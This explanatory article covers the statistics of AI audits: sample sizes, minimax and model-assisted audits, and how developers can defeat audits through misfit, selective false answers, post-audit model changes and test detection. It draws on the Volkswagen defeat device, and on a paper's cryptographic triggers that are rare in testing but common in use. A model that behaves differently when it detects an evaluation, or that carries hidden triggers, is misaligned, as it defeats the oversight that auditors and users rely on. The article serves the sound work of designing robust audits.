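# Can a developer exploit the assumptions behind an efficient AI audit?

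## What an efficient audit assumes and how a developer can break it

An AI audit is an independent check of whether an AI system meets a stated requirement, such as a limit on how differently a lender's software may treat two groups of applicants. The auditor may be a regulator, a hired firm or a group of researchers. The developer is the party whose system is being audited, whether it built the system or only runs it. In the simplest kind of audit, the auditor sends the system an input and receives an answer, which counts as one query. The auditor bases a verdict of pass or fail on a set of inputs called the audit set.

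Auditors can make only a limited number of queries to an AI system. One reason is that regulators have small staffs. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) cites Norway, where officials could engage with only a small fraction of companies even though the country is rich. Developers also have a reason to limit queries, because an outsider with enough answers could rebuild the system. Auditors therefore look for ways to use fewer queries, which requires them to assume something about the system.

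### A lender with a cutoff

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 1 to 1,000 and approves everyone at or above a cutoff the auditor does not know. The auditor first asks about an applicant who scores 500. If the lender refuses, the cutoff must be above 500, so the auditor asks about 750 next and keeps halving the remaining range. If the cutoff is 600, the auditor asks about 500, 750, 625, 562, 594, 610, 602, 598, 600 and 599. After these ten questions, the auditor knows the lender's decision at all 1,000 scores.

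Say the law limits the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Write h(x) = 1 when the lender approves applicant x, and A for the applicant's group. The gap is then

P(h(x) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(x) = 1 | A = 0).

An auditor who has each group's scores on file needs no further queries. If 60% of group 1 and 55% of group 0 score 600 or more, the gap is 5 percentage points. Without the cutoff, though, the auditor can't infer anything about the other 990 scores from ten answers.

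Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and point out that an auditor cannot reach a verdict from a system's answers without assuming where the inputs come from and what family of models the system belongs to. The family has to be wide enough to contain the real system, but narrow enough that the auditor can reach a verdict from a limited number of answers.

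### What the auditor took for granted

The lender's auditor made a distributional assumption, that the scores on file resemble those of current applicants. The auditor also assumed that the lender used a cutoff. This is a structural assumption, a claim about the system that lets an auditor use its answers to some inputs to predict its answers to others. Other audits assume that the system's rarest failures follow the same curve as its more common ones, or that a new model resembles earlier models. The lender's auditor also made an assumption about conduct, which is easy to overlook because it involves no mathematics. The auditor assumed that the lender's answers in the audit were the ones customers get, and that customers would continue to get them.

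If the structural assumption is false, the result is misfit. For example, the lender might also refuse everyone who scores from 650 to 740, perhaps to steer them towards a more expensive loan. None of the ten questions falls in that band, so all ten answers stay the same. If the band holds 10% of group 1 and 25% of group 0, the true approval rates are 50% and 30%. The true gap is then 20 percentage points, but the auditor reports 5. The lender can cause this error without lying or even knowing what the auditor assumed.

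A developer can break the assumption about conduct during the audit by answering selectively, giving the auditor answers that ordinary users would not get. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number of false answers needed by a developer who knows the audit set. With 400 queries, 200 from each group, each changed answer moves the measured gap between the groups by half a percentage point, so two false answers are enough to hide a gap that exceeds the limit by one point.

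The same assumption can also fail if the model changes after the audit. The lender answers truthfully, passes, and introduces the 650–740 refusal a month later. An auditor who repeated the same ten questions would get the same ten answers. Yan and Zhang built their theory around this possibility, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) also lets the developer switch after the audit to any model in the family that agrees with the recorded answers. Systems also change when no audit is involved. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice.

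The distributional assumption can fail, for instance, because the auditor's files are two years old and the people applying now are different. This is close to misfit, since a claim about the world is wrong but nobody has cheated. A developer can also cause the failure deliberately by building a system that behaves well on inputs that look like a test, which is a form of selective answering where the system itself does the selecting.

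### The Volkswagen case

The best-documented example comes from carmakers. Regulators test a car's emissions by running it through a prescribed pattern of speeds on a stand that lets the wheels turn while the car stays put. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators standardise and publish the test conditions so that an independent party can run the test openly and fairly. Manufacturers therefore also knew exactly what a test looks like.

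Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the published driving cycles used in emissions tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides during the test and emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. The company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed each time. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road and publishing the results in March 2014. By the department's account, Volkswagen employees then spent over 18 months offering regulators innocent explanations. According to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency responded in September 2015 by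 announcing that its compliance checks would include screening for defeat devices such as Volkswagen's software.

### A remedy for one failure may do nothing for another

The natural way to avoid misfit is to drop the structural assumption and check the model's decisions on a random sample of applicants, but this doesn't prevent the lender from changing the model later. Yan and Zhang give an example, illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose a group has 800 members and the family of possible models allows any pattern of approvals. The auditor samples 400 members at random, finds 120 approvals and estimates a rate of 30%, which is sound at the time. The lender then keeps those 400 decisions but changes the other 400 however it wants. The group's true approval rate can now be anywhere from 15% to 65% without contradicting any answer the auditor recorded.

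Random sampling does not help against selective answering either. A large random sample of false answers gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Hiding the questions makes selective answering harder, but it does not prevent the developer from changing the model after the audit or correct a poor choice of inputs. In the scheme that Godinot and colleagues propose, the auditor secretly draws the audit set from a longer list that both sides know. They warn that if this list does not represent real use, a pass may mean little outside it.

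Some experimental evidence suggests that the failures call for different resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network, and its access to the audited model's internals. Queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating the demographic parity gap of simple classifiers. Internal access was decisive, however, for detecting when a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. Because the classifiers were small and the auditors simulated, the exact trade-offs between resources probably do not transfer to large systems, though the difference between the tasks is more likely to.

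Cen and Alur are more optimistic about developers' conduct. They say one advantage of querying an AI system over interviewing a firm's staff is that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, while people can easily act differently when an auditor is watching. That holds when the auditor queries a fixed model directly, but the developer usually stands between the auditor and the model, so the match is not guaranteed.

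### Model-based, model-assisted and minimax audits

The ten-question audit of the lender is model-based, meaning its verdict is valid only if its assumption about the system is true. The term comes from survey statistics, where a statistician with a small sample and a theory about the population faces the same choice of whether to rely on the theory. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) explains that model-based inference has advantages when samples are small, but that it depends on a correctly specified model, and correctness is hard to verify.

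A model-assisted audit uses the assumption to save queries but bases its verdict on a random sample, so it stays valid even if the assumption is false. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) describes the basic tool, the difference estimator. The statistician predicts the answer for everyone, averages the predictions, and adds the average error found in a random sample.

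For the lender with the hidden refusal band, the cutoff rule predicts that 55% of group 0 gets a loan. The auditor now draws 200 members of that group at random and finds 50 whom the rule would approve but the lender refuses. The average error is −25 points, so the corrected estimate is 30%, the true rate. A real sample would give a figure near 30%, not exactly 30%. However bad the rule is, the correction is right on average, provided that every member of the group had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A bad rule does make the estimate less precise. If the lender had really used the cutoff, all 200 errors would have been zero and the sample would have added no noise. The predictor can also be more complex than a cutoff, since *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) develops the theory without tying it to any particular prediction method. All of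 this assumes that the lender answers honestly about the 200 people sampled.

A minimax audit does as well as possible against the worst system or developer that its rules allow. Yan and Zhang present theirs as a game. An opponent gives the least helpful answer it can to each question, but some model in the family must fit all the answers so far. The auditor picks each question so that the least helpful answer is still as helpful as possible. The game ends when the gaps of all the models still possible lie within 2ε of one another, where ε is the error the auditor will accept. The midpoint of their range is then within ε of the true gap.

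Halving is the minimax way to find a cutoff. There are 1,001 possible cutoffs, counting the one at which nobody gets a loan, and the opponent can answer any question in a way that leaves at least half of them possible. No plan can therefore guarantee finding the cutoff in fewer than ten questions. But the opponent in this game has to use a cutoff, and no cutoff refuses scores from 650 to 740 while approving lower ones. The audit is both minimax and model-based, so misfit defeats it as easily as it would a less careful design. An auditor's worst-case guarantee covers only the cases the auditor considered.

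### Who moves first, and who knows what

The number of answers a developer must falsify depends heavily on whether it commits to them before or after seeing the audit set. In the calculation by Godinot and colleagues, two false answers out of 400 were enough because the developer saw the audit set before replying. Suppose instead that both sides agree on a list of 2,000 applicants, half from each group, and the developer commits to an answer for each before the auditor secretly draws 400. The auditor still sees only 400 answers, but the developer must falsify at least ten to lower the gap on the whole list by one point, and considerably more to be confident that a random draw will pass. Each extra false answer also risks contradicting one that the auditor already knows from another source.

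An auditor can also send questions one at a time. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a developer can manipulate an audit more easily when all the queries arrive together, and that the auditor then can't use one answer to choose the next question. But sending questions one at a time doesn't by itself stop the developer from predicting them. A lender that knows its own cutoff and knows that the auditor halves the range each time can work out all ten questions beforehand.

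The same paper also proves that a developer who knows the auditor's prior can always look both fair and honest. The prior is the set of models the auditor considers plausible for the task before the audit, and the auditor uses it to judge whether the answers look honest. At least one model in this set must satisfy the fairness rule, or the auditor could fail the developer without asking any questions. A developer who knows the set can therefore answer as such a model would.

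After the verdict, the developer can change the model, knowing what the auditor asked. An audit can allow for this in advance if its estimate stays within the error bound for every model in the family that agrees with the recorded answers. Yan and Zhang call such an audit manipulation-proof. The ten questions meet this condition as long as the lender keeps to cutoffs, because a refusal at 599 and an approval at 600 leave only one possible cutoff.

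### Why the theorems concern demographic parity

Most of the mathematical results on these questions are about the demographic parity gap, largely because an auditor can compute it from decisions and group membership alone, without knowing which decisions were correct. Comparing approval rates among people who would have repaid requires knowing who would have repaid, which nobody can observe for applicants the lender rejected. Using the demographic parity gap lets Yan and Zhang treat the population as known and the lender's decisions as the only unknown.

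Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call demographic parity the easiest metric for a developer to manipulate because it depends only on outcomes. The developer can approve more people from the disadvantaged group without regard to whether they will repay. Results about demographic parity therefore tend to be pessimistic about how well audits can resist manipulation.

Much of this also applies to tests for dangerous behaviour. Godinot and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to any measure for which one can bound the effect of a single answer. The share of requests to which a chatbot gives dangerous instructions is such a measure, since changing one answer among m queries changes the share by 1/m. The points about hidden questions, commitment and later change apply too, but somebody has to judge whether each answer is dangerous.

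The savings from assuming a narrow family of models are much less likely to carry over to large language models, which don't belong to any family nearly that narrow. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* notes that Yan and Zhang demonstrated their algorithm only with linear models on small datasets.

Worst-case requirements are even harder to audit. Cen and Alur express a ban on severe harm as a limit on the maximum loss over a set of inputs, and a single unseen input can push the maximum over that limit while barely changing the average. Auditors who see only a model's answers can't reliably estimate even the average if the inputs that trigger the failure are rare in testing and common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves this for cases where the expected number of triggers among the test queries is small. If one test input in 10,000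 triggers the failure, there is about a 90% chance that an audit of 1,000 random queries will miss it, even if one input in ten triggers it once the system is in use.

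## Work out the cost of an audit that assumes nothing about the model

Ten queries were enough for the lender's auditor only because the lender used a cutoff. An auditor who doesn't want to assume a cutoff can estimate the overall approval rate from a random sample. This works whether the lender uses a cutoff, a neural network or a clerk's arbitrary decisions. An auditor can judge any shortcut by comparing the number of queries it needs with the number random sampling needs.

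### Measuring a rate or a gap

The calculation rests on an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Here each quantity is a decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. After m random queries, the chance that the sample's approval rate misses the true rate by ε or more is at most

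2 exp(−2mε²).

The auditor sets this equal to η, the accepted probability of a wrong verdict, and solves for m:

m = ln(2/η) / (2ε²).

An audit with an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence (ε = η = 0.05) takes 738 queries. The formula doesn't include the number of applicants or anything about the model, so 738 queries are enough for a small-town lender or a national one. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the figure only to 1,060. Reducing the error adds far more queries because ε is squared, so halving it quadruples the number required.

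Measuring a gap between two groups takes more queries because the auditor has to estimate two rates. The simplest method splits the allowed error and risk equally between the groups, so the auditor must estimate each rate to within 0.025 at 97.5% confidence. That takes about 3,506 queries per group, or 7,012 in all. The bound that Godinot and colleagues use in their proof gives the same number.

Much of that sample size comes from the method of proof. Splitting the error guards against both estimates being off by the full 0.025 in opposite directions, which rarely happens. If the auditor applies Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference between the two sample rates, the requirement falls to ln(2/η)/ε² samples per group, or 1,476. Both calculations give valid guarantees, so an auditor who is given a sample size should ask which one produced it.

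| Accepted error ε | One rate | Gap, splitting the error (per group) | Gap, calculated directly (per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 877 | 369 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 3,506 | 1,476 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 21,911 | 9,223 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 87,641 | 36,889 |

All these figures are for 95% confidence. They also allow for the hardest case, a true rate near 50%, so they are higher than necessary for uncommon events. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the standard large-sample approximation for small failure rates, in which the required number of tests is proportional to the rate. Measuring a failure rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point requires about 1,540 tests under that approximation and nearly 74,000 under Hoeffding's inequality. However, to use the approximation, the auditor needs a rough idea of the rate before starting.

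An auditor who knows nothing about the model can't avoid the 1/ε² growth by choosing questions more cleverly. Yan and Zhang prove this for families of models with a high VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family can label in every possible way. If that dimension is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 0.025, the number of queries must grow in proportion to 1/ε² or to the dimension, whichever is smaller. With fewer queries, the auditor will fail on some model in the family more than one time in eight. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) describes an auditor that needs no knowledge of the family. That auditor also needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to estimate a gap between groups, but only about 1/ε to estimate how often a small change to an input changes the answer.

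### Finding a rare failure

Sometimes the auditor only needs to be fairly sure of seeing a failure at least once if it is common enough to matter. Let ρ be the share of random test inputs that trigger it. All m queries miss it with probability (1 − ρ)^m, which is at most e^(−ρm), so

m = ln(1/η) / ρ

queries are enough to see it with probability 1 − η. At 95% confidence ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, and a failure that strikes once in 10,000 inputs takes about 30,000 queries. Conversely, an auditor who runs 30,000 tests and sees no failure can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

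*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). It credits Littlewood and Strigini (1993) with the point that it takes very many trials to show that a failure probability is very small.

Testing a system's safeguards separately can save tests, but it relies on a structural assumption, such as that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a chatbot has been trained to refuse dangerous requests and a filter also checks its answers, and each safeguard lets through one dangerous request in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000 requests, and the auditor could check each safeguard with about 300 tests. But the same requests may get past both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that when failures may depend on one another in any way, testing the components of such a system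 has no advantage over testing the whole.

The 95% level is a convention, and a regulator might reasonably want more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on deliberate attempts to make AI systems misbehave, derives the level from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the evaluator initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evaluator then needs at least 915 tests without a failure for a harm rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. These are about three times the 95% figures. According to the paper, the first number is comfortably within reach of existing practice and the last is out of reach. Sending 92,097 prompts is easy, but someone or something has to judge the answers. Auditors who can't manage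 that may try to extrapolate from near-failures, which requires a new assumption about how failures are distributed.

The formula also doesn't measure how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) considers an evaluator who wants to limit the chance that the next input produces a failure unlike any seen so far. Without assumptions about the inputs, the evaluator can't guarantee any limit below 100% before testing. For example, suppose a system produces one of a million equally likely failures on every input. After 10,000 tests, the evaluator has seen at most 1% of them, so the next failure has at least a 99% chance of being new. The paper's method therefore uses a sequential test, in which the results determine when to stop.

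### Honest answers and later changes

All these calculations still assume the developer answers honestly. With 3,506 people per group, a developer who knows the audit set needs at least 36 false answers to hide one percentage point of the gap, about the same share of answers as two in 400.

They also assume that the model stays the same. The lender who kept 400 recorded decisions and changed the other 400 is an example of a general construction by Yan and Zhang. In it, one group has 2n members, where n = 1/ε², and the model family allows any pattern of decisions within that group. Nobody in the other group gets a loan, so the gap is the first group's approval rate. Querying n members at random estimates the gap to within roughly ε, but changing the other n decisions later can move the gap by up to 1/2. This can happen for any ε, however small, if the group is large enough.

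The problem is worse in large populations, because the sample doesn't grow with them. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* shows that if a developer's models can produce any pattern of decisions, the width of the range of possible gaps is exactly 2 minus the queried shares of the two groups. The 2 is the full distance from a gap of −1 to a gap of +1. With 100,000 people in each group, querying 3,506 from each covers about 3.5% of each group and leaves a range 1.93 wide. To reduce the width to 2ε = 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95% of both groups. The width depends on how many people the auditor queries, not which ones, so no method beats random sampling against such a developer.

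That range covers movement in both directions. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) ask how much the gap can widen if the auditor uses every query on a decision the developer would most like to change. Those decisions are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other. If there are N of them and the larger group has s members, the gap can still grow by at least (N − m)/s after m queries. For two groups of 1,000 with approval rates of 50% and 45%, N is 500 + 450 = 950, so after 400 such queries a gap of 5 percentage points can still grow to 60.

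No ordinary lender would refuse hundreds of good customers just to make the gap as large as possible. Most real models also couldn't produce a gap that large while matching the recorded answers. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that agreed with those answers, the gap grew much less than the bound allows. For logistic regression on data about reoffending in the United States, the gap could vary very little after about 50 queries. The worst-case figures are right for an auditor who knows nothing about the model, but even modest knowledge of it may rule out most of the gap those figures allow.

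### When test inputs differ from real use

Random sampling also relies on test inputs that resemble real ones. The sample sizes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* assume that test cases are drawn at random from a model of the conditions the system will meet, and the paper notes that existing test cases often follow some other distribution. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, by Vishal Srivastava, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. If 5% of real use consists of situations missing from the tests, the estimated rate of harm can be off by as much as five percentage points, in addition to any sampling error, no matter how many tests the auditor runs.

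Srivastava's main theorem turns this into a lower bound on the auditor's error. It compares a safe model with one that gives identical answers except on certain trigger inputs, where it does harm. Triggers make up a share ρ of test inputs and a larger share ρ′ of inputs in use. Harm is measured from 0 to 1, and the loss gap, L, is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and all others. The two models' average harm in use therefore differs by at least ρ′L.

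The auditor draws m test inputs at random. With probability (1 − ρ)^m none of them is a trigger, and the two models then produce exactly the same answers. Now let a coin toss decide which model the auditor faces. Whatever figure the auditor reports will lie on one side or the other of the midpoint between the two models' harm, so it amounts to a guess about which model it is. If the answers are identical, the guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess means an error of at least ρ′L/2. Multiplying these together gives an expected error of at least

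(ρ′L/4)(1 − ρ)^m.

This is an average over the two models, so the auditor must do at least this badly on one of them.

Suppose one test input in 100,000 is a trigger (ρ = 0.00001), one input in ten is a trigger in use (ρ′ = 0.1), triggers always cause harm and nothing else does (L = 1), and the auditor sends 10,000 queries. The auditor then has about a 90% chance of seeing no trigger. The true rate of harm is either 0% or 10%, and the lower bound on the auditor's average error is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The actual error is larger. An auditor who can't tell the models apart and reports 5% is off by five points either way, and a slightly tighter version of the argument doubles the bound to about 0.045.

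This auditor would need about 300,000 test inputs to have a 95% chance of encountering a single trigger. About 30 inputs drawn at random from real use would give the same chance, so auditors have a strong reason to ask for them when negotiating access.

### How far the theorem reaches

The paper's abstract extends the conclusion to every evaluator who sees only a model's answers, but the theorem covers just those who draw their inputs at random from the test distribution. Many auditors instead choose inputs by following up odd answers, or by thinking of a condition such as snow and testing the model on it.

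Srivastava has a second theorem for auditors who choose each question in light of earlier answers, but it is much weaker. Its proof places the triggers at random among all possible inputs, so earlier answers don't help the auditor find the next trigger. Each query then has a chance ρ of hitting one, but so does each input from a real user, on average, which makes triggers as rare in use as in testing. The bound becomes (ρL/4)(1 − mρ), which is about 0.000002 in the example, an error that hardly any auditor would mind.

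Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers rare among an auditor's questions but common in use. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the input is a trigger if they match under such a function. Whoever holds the key can produce matching inputs at will, so every input in use can be a trigger, but an auditor with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one.

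This result assumes that such functions exist, which is unproven, and that the auditor can't run the function in its easy direction. An auditor who could do so would easily build a matching input. Ordinary users don't type cryptographic matches into their messages, so something would have to add them, such as the developer's own software between the user and the model. An auditor who could send queries through that software would set off the trigger just as users do. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a special audit interface, but an auditor can learn little from it about models that nobody has deliberately rigged. Srivastava likewise says that the bounds in general concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

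The paper's final result covers white-box access, where the auditor can examine the model's internal state and uses a probe to detect whether a trigger is active. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1, so γ is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. According to the theorem, 18 ln(12/η)/(γ²ε²) samples are enough to estimate harm in use to within ε.

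This is less helpful than it looks, because the auditor must already know how accurate the probe is and the samples must include inputs from real use. With a perfect probe and ε = η = 0.05, the formula requires 39,461 inputs from use and as many again from testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor who can sample inputs from use at random and score the harm in each answer needs only 738 inputs and no probe.

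The proof also makes a mistake in how it averages harm. It takes separate averages for the inputs that the probe flags and those it clears, but treats each as if it came from the full sample. Its correction for the probe's mistakes fails too. Suppose triggers make up 10% of inputs in use and always cause harm, other inputs never do, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Even with unlimited data from real use, the paper's estimate settles at about 1.2%, although the true rate of harm is 10%. Simply averaging the harm over the same inputs would give the right answer. The simulations by Goyal, Cen and Ho, in which internal access helped catch substituted answers, are better evidence of what an auditor gains from looking inside a model.

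## Assume a family of models and ask fewer questions

An auditor who assumes nothing about the lender needs 2,952 random queries to measure the gap to within five points at 95% confidence, or about 7,000 by the more cautious calculation. An auditor who knows the lender uses a cutoff needs at most ten. Each answer rules out every cutoff that would have produced a different answer. Yan and Zhang call the set of remaining models the version space. The auditor can stop once all the models in it have similar gaps, even if many are left.

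### The fewest questions that will do

Suppose a smaller lender sorts applicants into four grades, with 4 the best, and lends to everyone at or above a cutoff grade that the auditor doesn't know. The auditor knows what share of each group's applicants is in each grade, and so can calculate the gap for every possible cutoff.

| Lowest grade approved | Approval rate, group 1 | Approval rate, group 0 | Gap (points) |
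|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The auditor will accept an error of 5 points, so it can stop when the remaining possible gaps lie within 10 points of one another. It first asks about grade 1. If the lender approves, it must approve everybody, and the gap is zero. If the lender refuses, the auditor asks about grade 4. A refusal means that nobody gets a loan, and the gap is again zero. An approval leaves three possible cutoffs with gaps of 20, 30 and 20 points, so the auditor reports 25. Two questions are always enough, although finding the exact cutoff could take three. One question is too few, because whichever grade the auditor picks, one answer leaves possible gaps that differ by as much as 30 points.

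Yan and Zhang define this minimum for any finite family. Write V for the version space and V[x, y] for the models in V that give answer y to question x. If the gaps in V span at most 2ε, Cost(V) = 0. Otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]).

The auditor plays against an unhelpful opponent, choosing each question x to keep the number of questions still needed small, while the opponent chooses each answer y to make it large. An auditor who always picks the best x never needs more questions than the Cost of the whole family. If the auditor asks fewer, the opponent can always give answers that fit two models whose gaps differ by more than 2ε. The auditor then reports the same figure for both models, and it is off by more than ε for at least one of them.

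The same reasoning makes the audit manipulation-proof, as long as the auditor's questions depend only on earlier answers and not on chance. Any model in the family that agrees with the recorded answers would have led to the same audit, so the estimate must be accurate for it too.

An auditor who chooses questions at random can sometimes ask far fewer, but loses this protection. Suppose nobody in group 0 gets a loan, group 1 has 10,000 members, and the family allows any pattern of decisions among them. To measure the gap to within 25 points with 90% confidence, the auditor needs to ask about only 24 members of group 1, chosen at random. An auditor who doesn't choose at random needs to ask about 5,000, because the remaining members could all get loans or all be refused.

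### Most families are too complicated for the best plan

For a single cutoff, a computer can find the best plan easily because the cutoffs still possible always form an unbroken run, and 1,001 cutoffs have only 501,501 such runs. A family of 1,001 unrelated rules could have up to 2^1001 different version spaces, or sets of rules still possible.

Yan and Zhang prove that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. An audit plan is a decision tree in which each branching point is a question, and finding the shallowest decision tree is known to be hard. They show that even approximating Cost to within a factor of 0.3 ln(number of models), about two for 1,001 rules, is intractable under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

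In their practical alternative, the auditor guesses the lender's model and prepares a list of questions that would settle the audit if the guess were right. To build the list, the auditor finds the models with the largest and smallest gaps among those that agree with the guess on every question listed so far. If these gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor adds questions on which either model disagrees with the guess, and searches again. The auditor puts the list to the lender only when it is complete. If every answer matches the guess, the audit is over. Otherwise, the auditor uses the mismatch to make a better guess. With a suitable guessing method, the auditor of a lender with 1,001 possible cutoffs makes at most nine wrong guesses.

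The proven limit on the number of queries is loose. For those 1,001 cutoffs, it is several hundred times the best possible number, not counting a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Asking about all 1,000 scores would take fewer queries than that limit.

Yan and Zhang tested their method on logistic regression models, a common kind of linear model, which they trained on American data about reoffending and on data about students' exam results. With budgets from 20 to 120 queries, their method always left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling. It also beat a standard method that asks only about people on whom the remaining models disagree, though neither of these two methods had a consistently lower average error in its estimates. The audited models belonged to the assumed family by construction, so the experiments don't test how the method performs on models outside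 it.

### Rules that weigh several features

A linear rule multiplies each of an applicant's features by a weight, adds up the results and approves if the total is high enough. Yan and Zhang show how to audit such a rule when each group's features follow a normal distribution that the auditor knows. The auditor starts from the group's average applicant, changes one feature at a time, and uses binary search to find where the decision flips.

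Suppose the lender refuses the average applicant, the two features are independent, and the decision flips at 1.5 standard deviations on one and 2 on the other. The nearest applicants who would get a loan are then

1 / √(1/1.5² + 1/2²) = 1.2

standard deviations from the average. The group's approval rate is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.2, which is about 11.5%. The auditor does the same for the other group and subtracts.

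For an error of five points, the published procedure takes at most 74 queries with two features and 482 with ten. Yan and Zhang also prove that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of the number of features and 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so with enough features an auditor gains little over random sampling.

The procedure relies on invented applicants, some of them very unrealistic. In the two-feature example, some are about 190 standard deviations from the average. A developer could easily recognise these as tests and treat them differently from real applicants. An auditor who uses only realistic applicants avoids this problem but can't rely on the same guarantee.

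### Why misfit goes unnoticed

The hidden refusals from 650 to 740 changed none of the auditor's ten answers, and the version space shrank to a single, incorrect model.

Even if the assumption is false, halving can't produce a set of answers that no cutoff would give. Some of the remaining cutoffs would approve the next applicant and others would refuse, so either answer fits at least one of them. To find a contradiction, the auditor has to ask about applicants on whom all the remaining cutoffs agree, for instance by checking the fitted rule on a random sample. An efficient search leaves out these questions because they don't narrow the version space.

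The auditor could instead assume a wider family, which allows one band of refusals above the cutoff and in which every unbroken stretch of approvals or refusals covers at least 50 scores. Asking about every 50th score takes 20 questions and can't miss a stretch. The rule has at most three edges, the cutoff and the two ends of the band, and halving finds each one in six more questions, for a total of 38. With this audit, the auditor would have found the true rule, which approves from 600 to 649, refuses from 650 to 740 and approves from 741 up.

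That is still far fewer than 2,952. But a lender who refused a band of 49 scores could defeat the new audit in the same way, and the auditor must ask more questions to allow for narrower bands. If a stretch can be a single score wide and the rule can have any number of edges, the auditor must ask about all 1,000 scores to know the rule.

### Families that can fit any set of decisions

At that extreme, the auditor can't infer one decision from another, so the range of possible gaps depends only on the share of each group the auditor queries. The formula in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* shows that querying 10% of each group leaves a range 1.8 wide, out of a maximum of 2.

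The auditor can still choose how to divide the queries between the groups. If the groups have 900 and 100 members, dividing 100 queries in proportion to group size leaves a range of 1.8, while using them all to query the whole smaller group leaves a range of 1. But querying only the smaller group would be a poor way to measure the present gap, because the auditor would learn nothing about the larger group.

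An auditor who doesn't know the model's family faces the same range of 1.8, however simple the model is. Knowing the family is therefore necessary to improve on random sampling, but it isn't sufficient, because the family may be flexible enough to fit anything.

The same paper gives an intermediate example, a model that works like a dictionary, storing decisions for up to k people and refusing everyone else. Suppose there are 300 people in group 1 and 700 in group 0, and the auditor queries 10% of each and gets only refusals. If k is 100, the lender could later approve 100 people in either group, so the range is 100/300 + 100/700, or about 0.48. If k is 630 or more, the lender could approve every unqueried member of either group, and the range is back to 1.8. Each approval the auditor records takes up one of the k entries, so when k is small, the auditor gains by asking about people the lender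 is likely to approve. This advantage disappears once k is large enough.

To see where real models fall, the researchers tried 500 settings of four model types: linear models, perceptrons (also a linear method), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They used three datasets, with 395 students, 6,172 criminal defendants and 22,268 people whose incomes the models had to predict. For each setting, they drew random audit sets of 10% of the data and searched for the largest and smallest gaps a model could have while matching the recorded answers. They also measured how well a family can fit random labels, which is called its capacity.

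The range grew with capacity on all three datasets. On the two larger ones, linear models and perceptrons allowed almost no later change. Some tree settings on the student and income data could fit almost any labels, so no audit could beat random sampling for them. On the defendant data, no family had much capacity, and the ranges were smaller. Dataset size also matters, since even linear models were sometimes hard to audit with only 395 students.

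### How far the gap can grow in one direction

The range includes changes that would make the lender fairer. Verma and colleagues count only the harmful changes in their bound, (N − m)/s. Here N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, and s is the size of the larger group.

Suppose each group has 500 members and the lender approves half of each. It can widen the gap by approving the 250 people it refused in one group and refusing the 250 it approved in the other, so N is 500. If the auditor uses all 100 queries on these people, the lender can still reverse the other 400 decisions. Each reversal moves the gap by 1/500, so the gap can grow from zero to 0.8.

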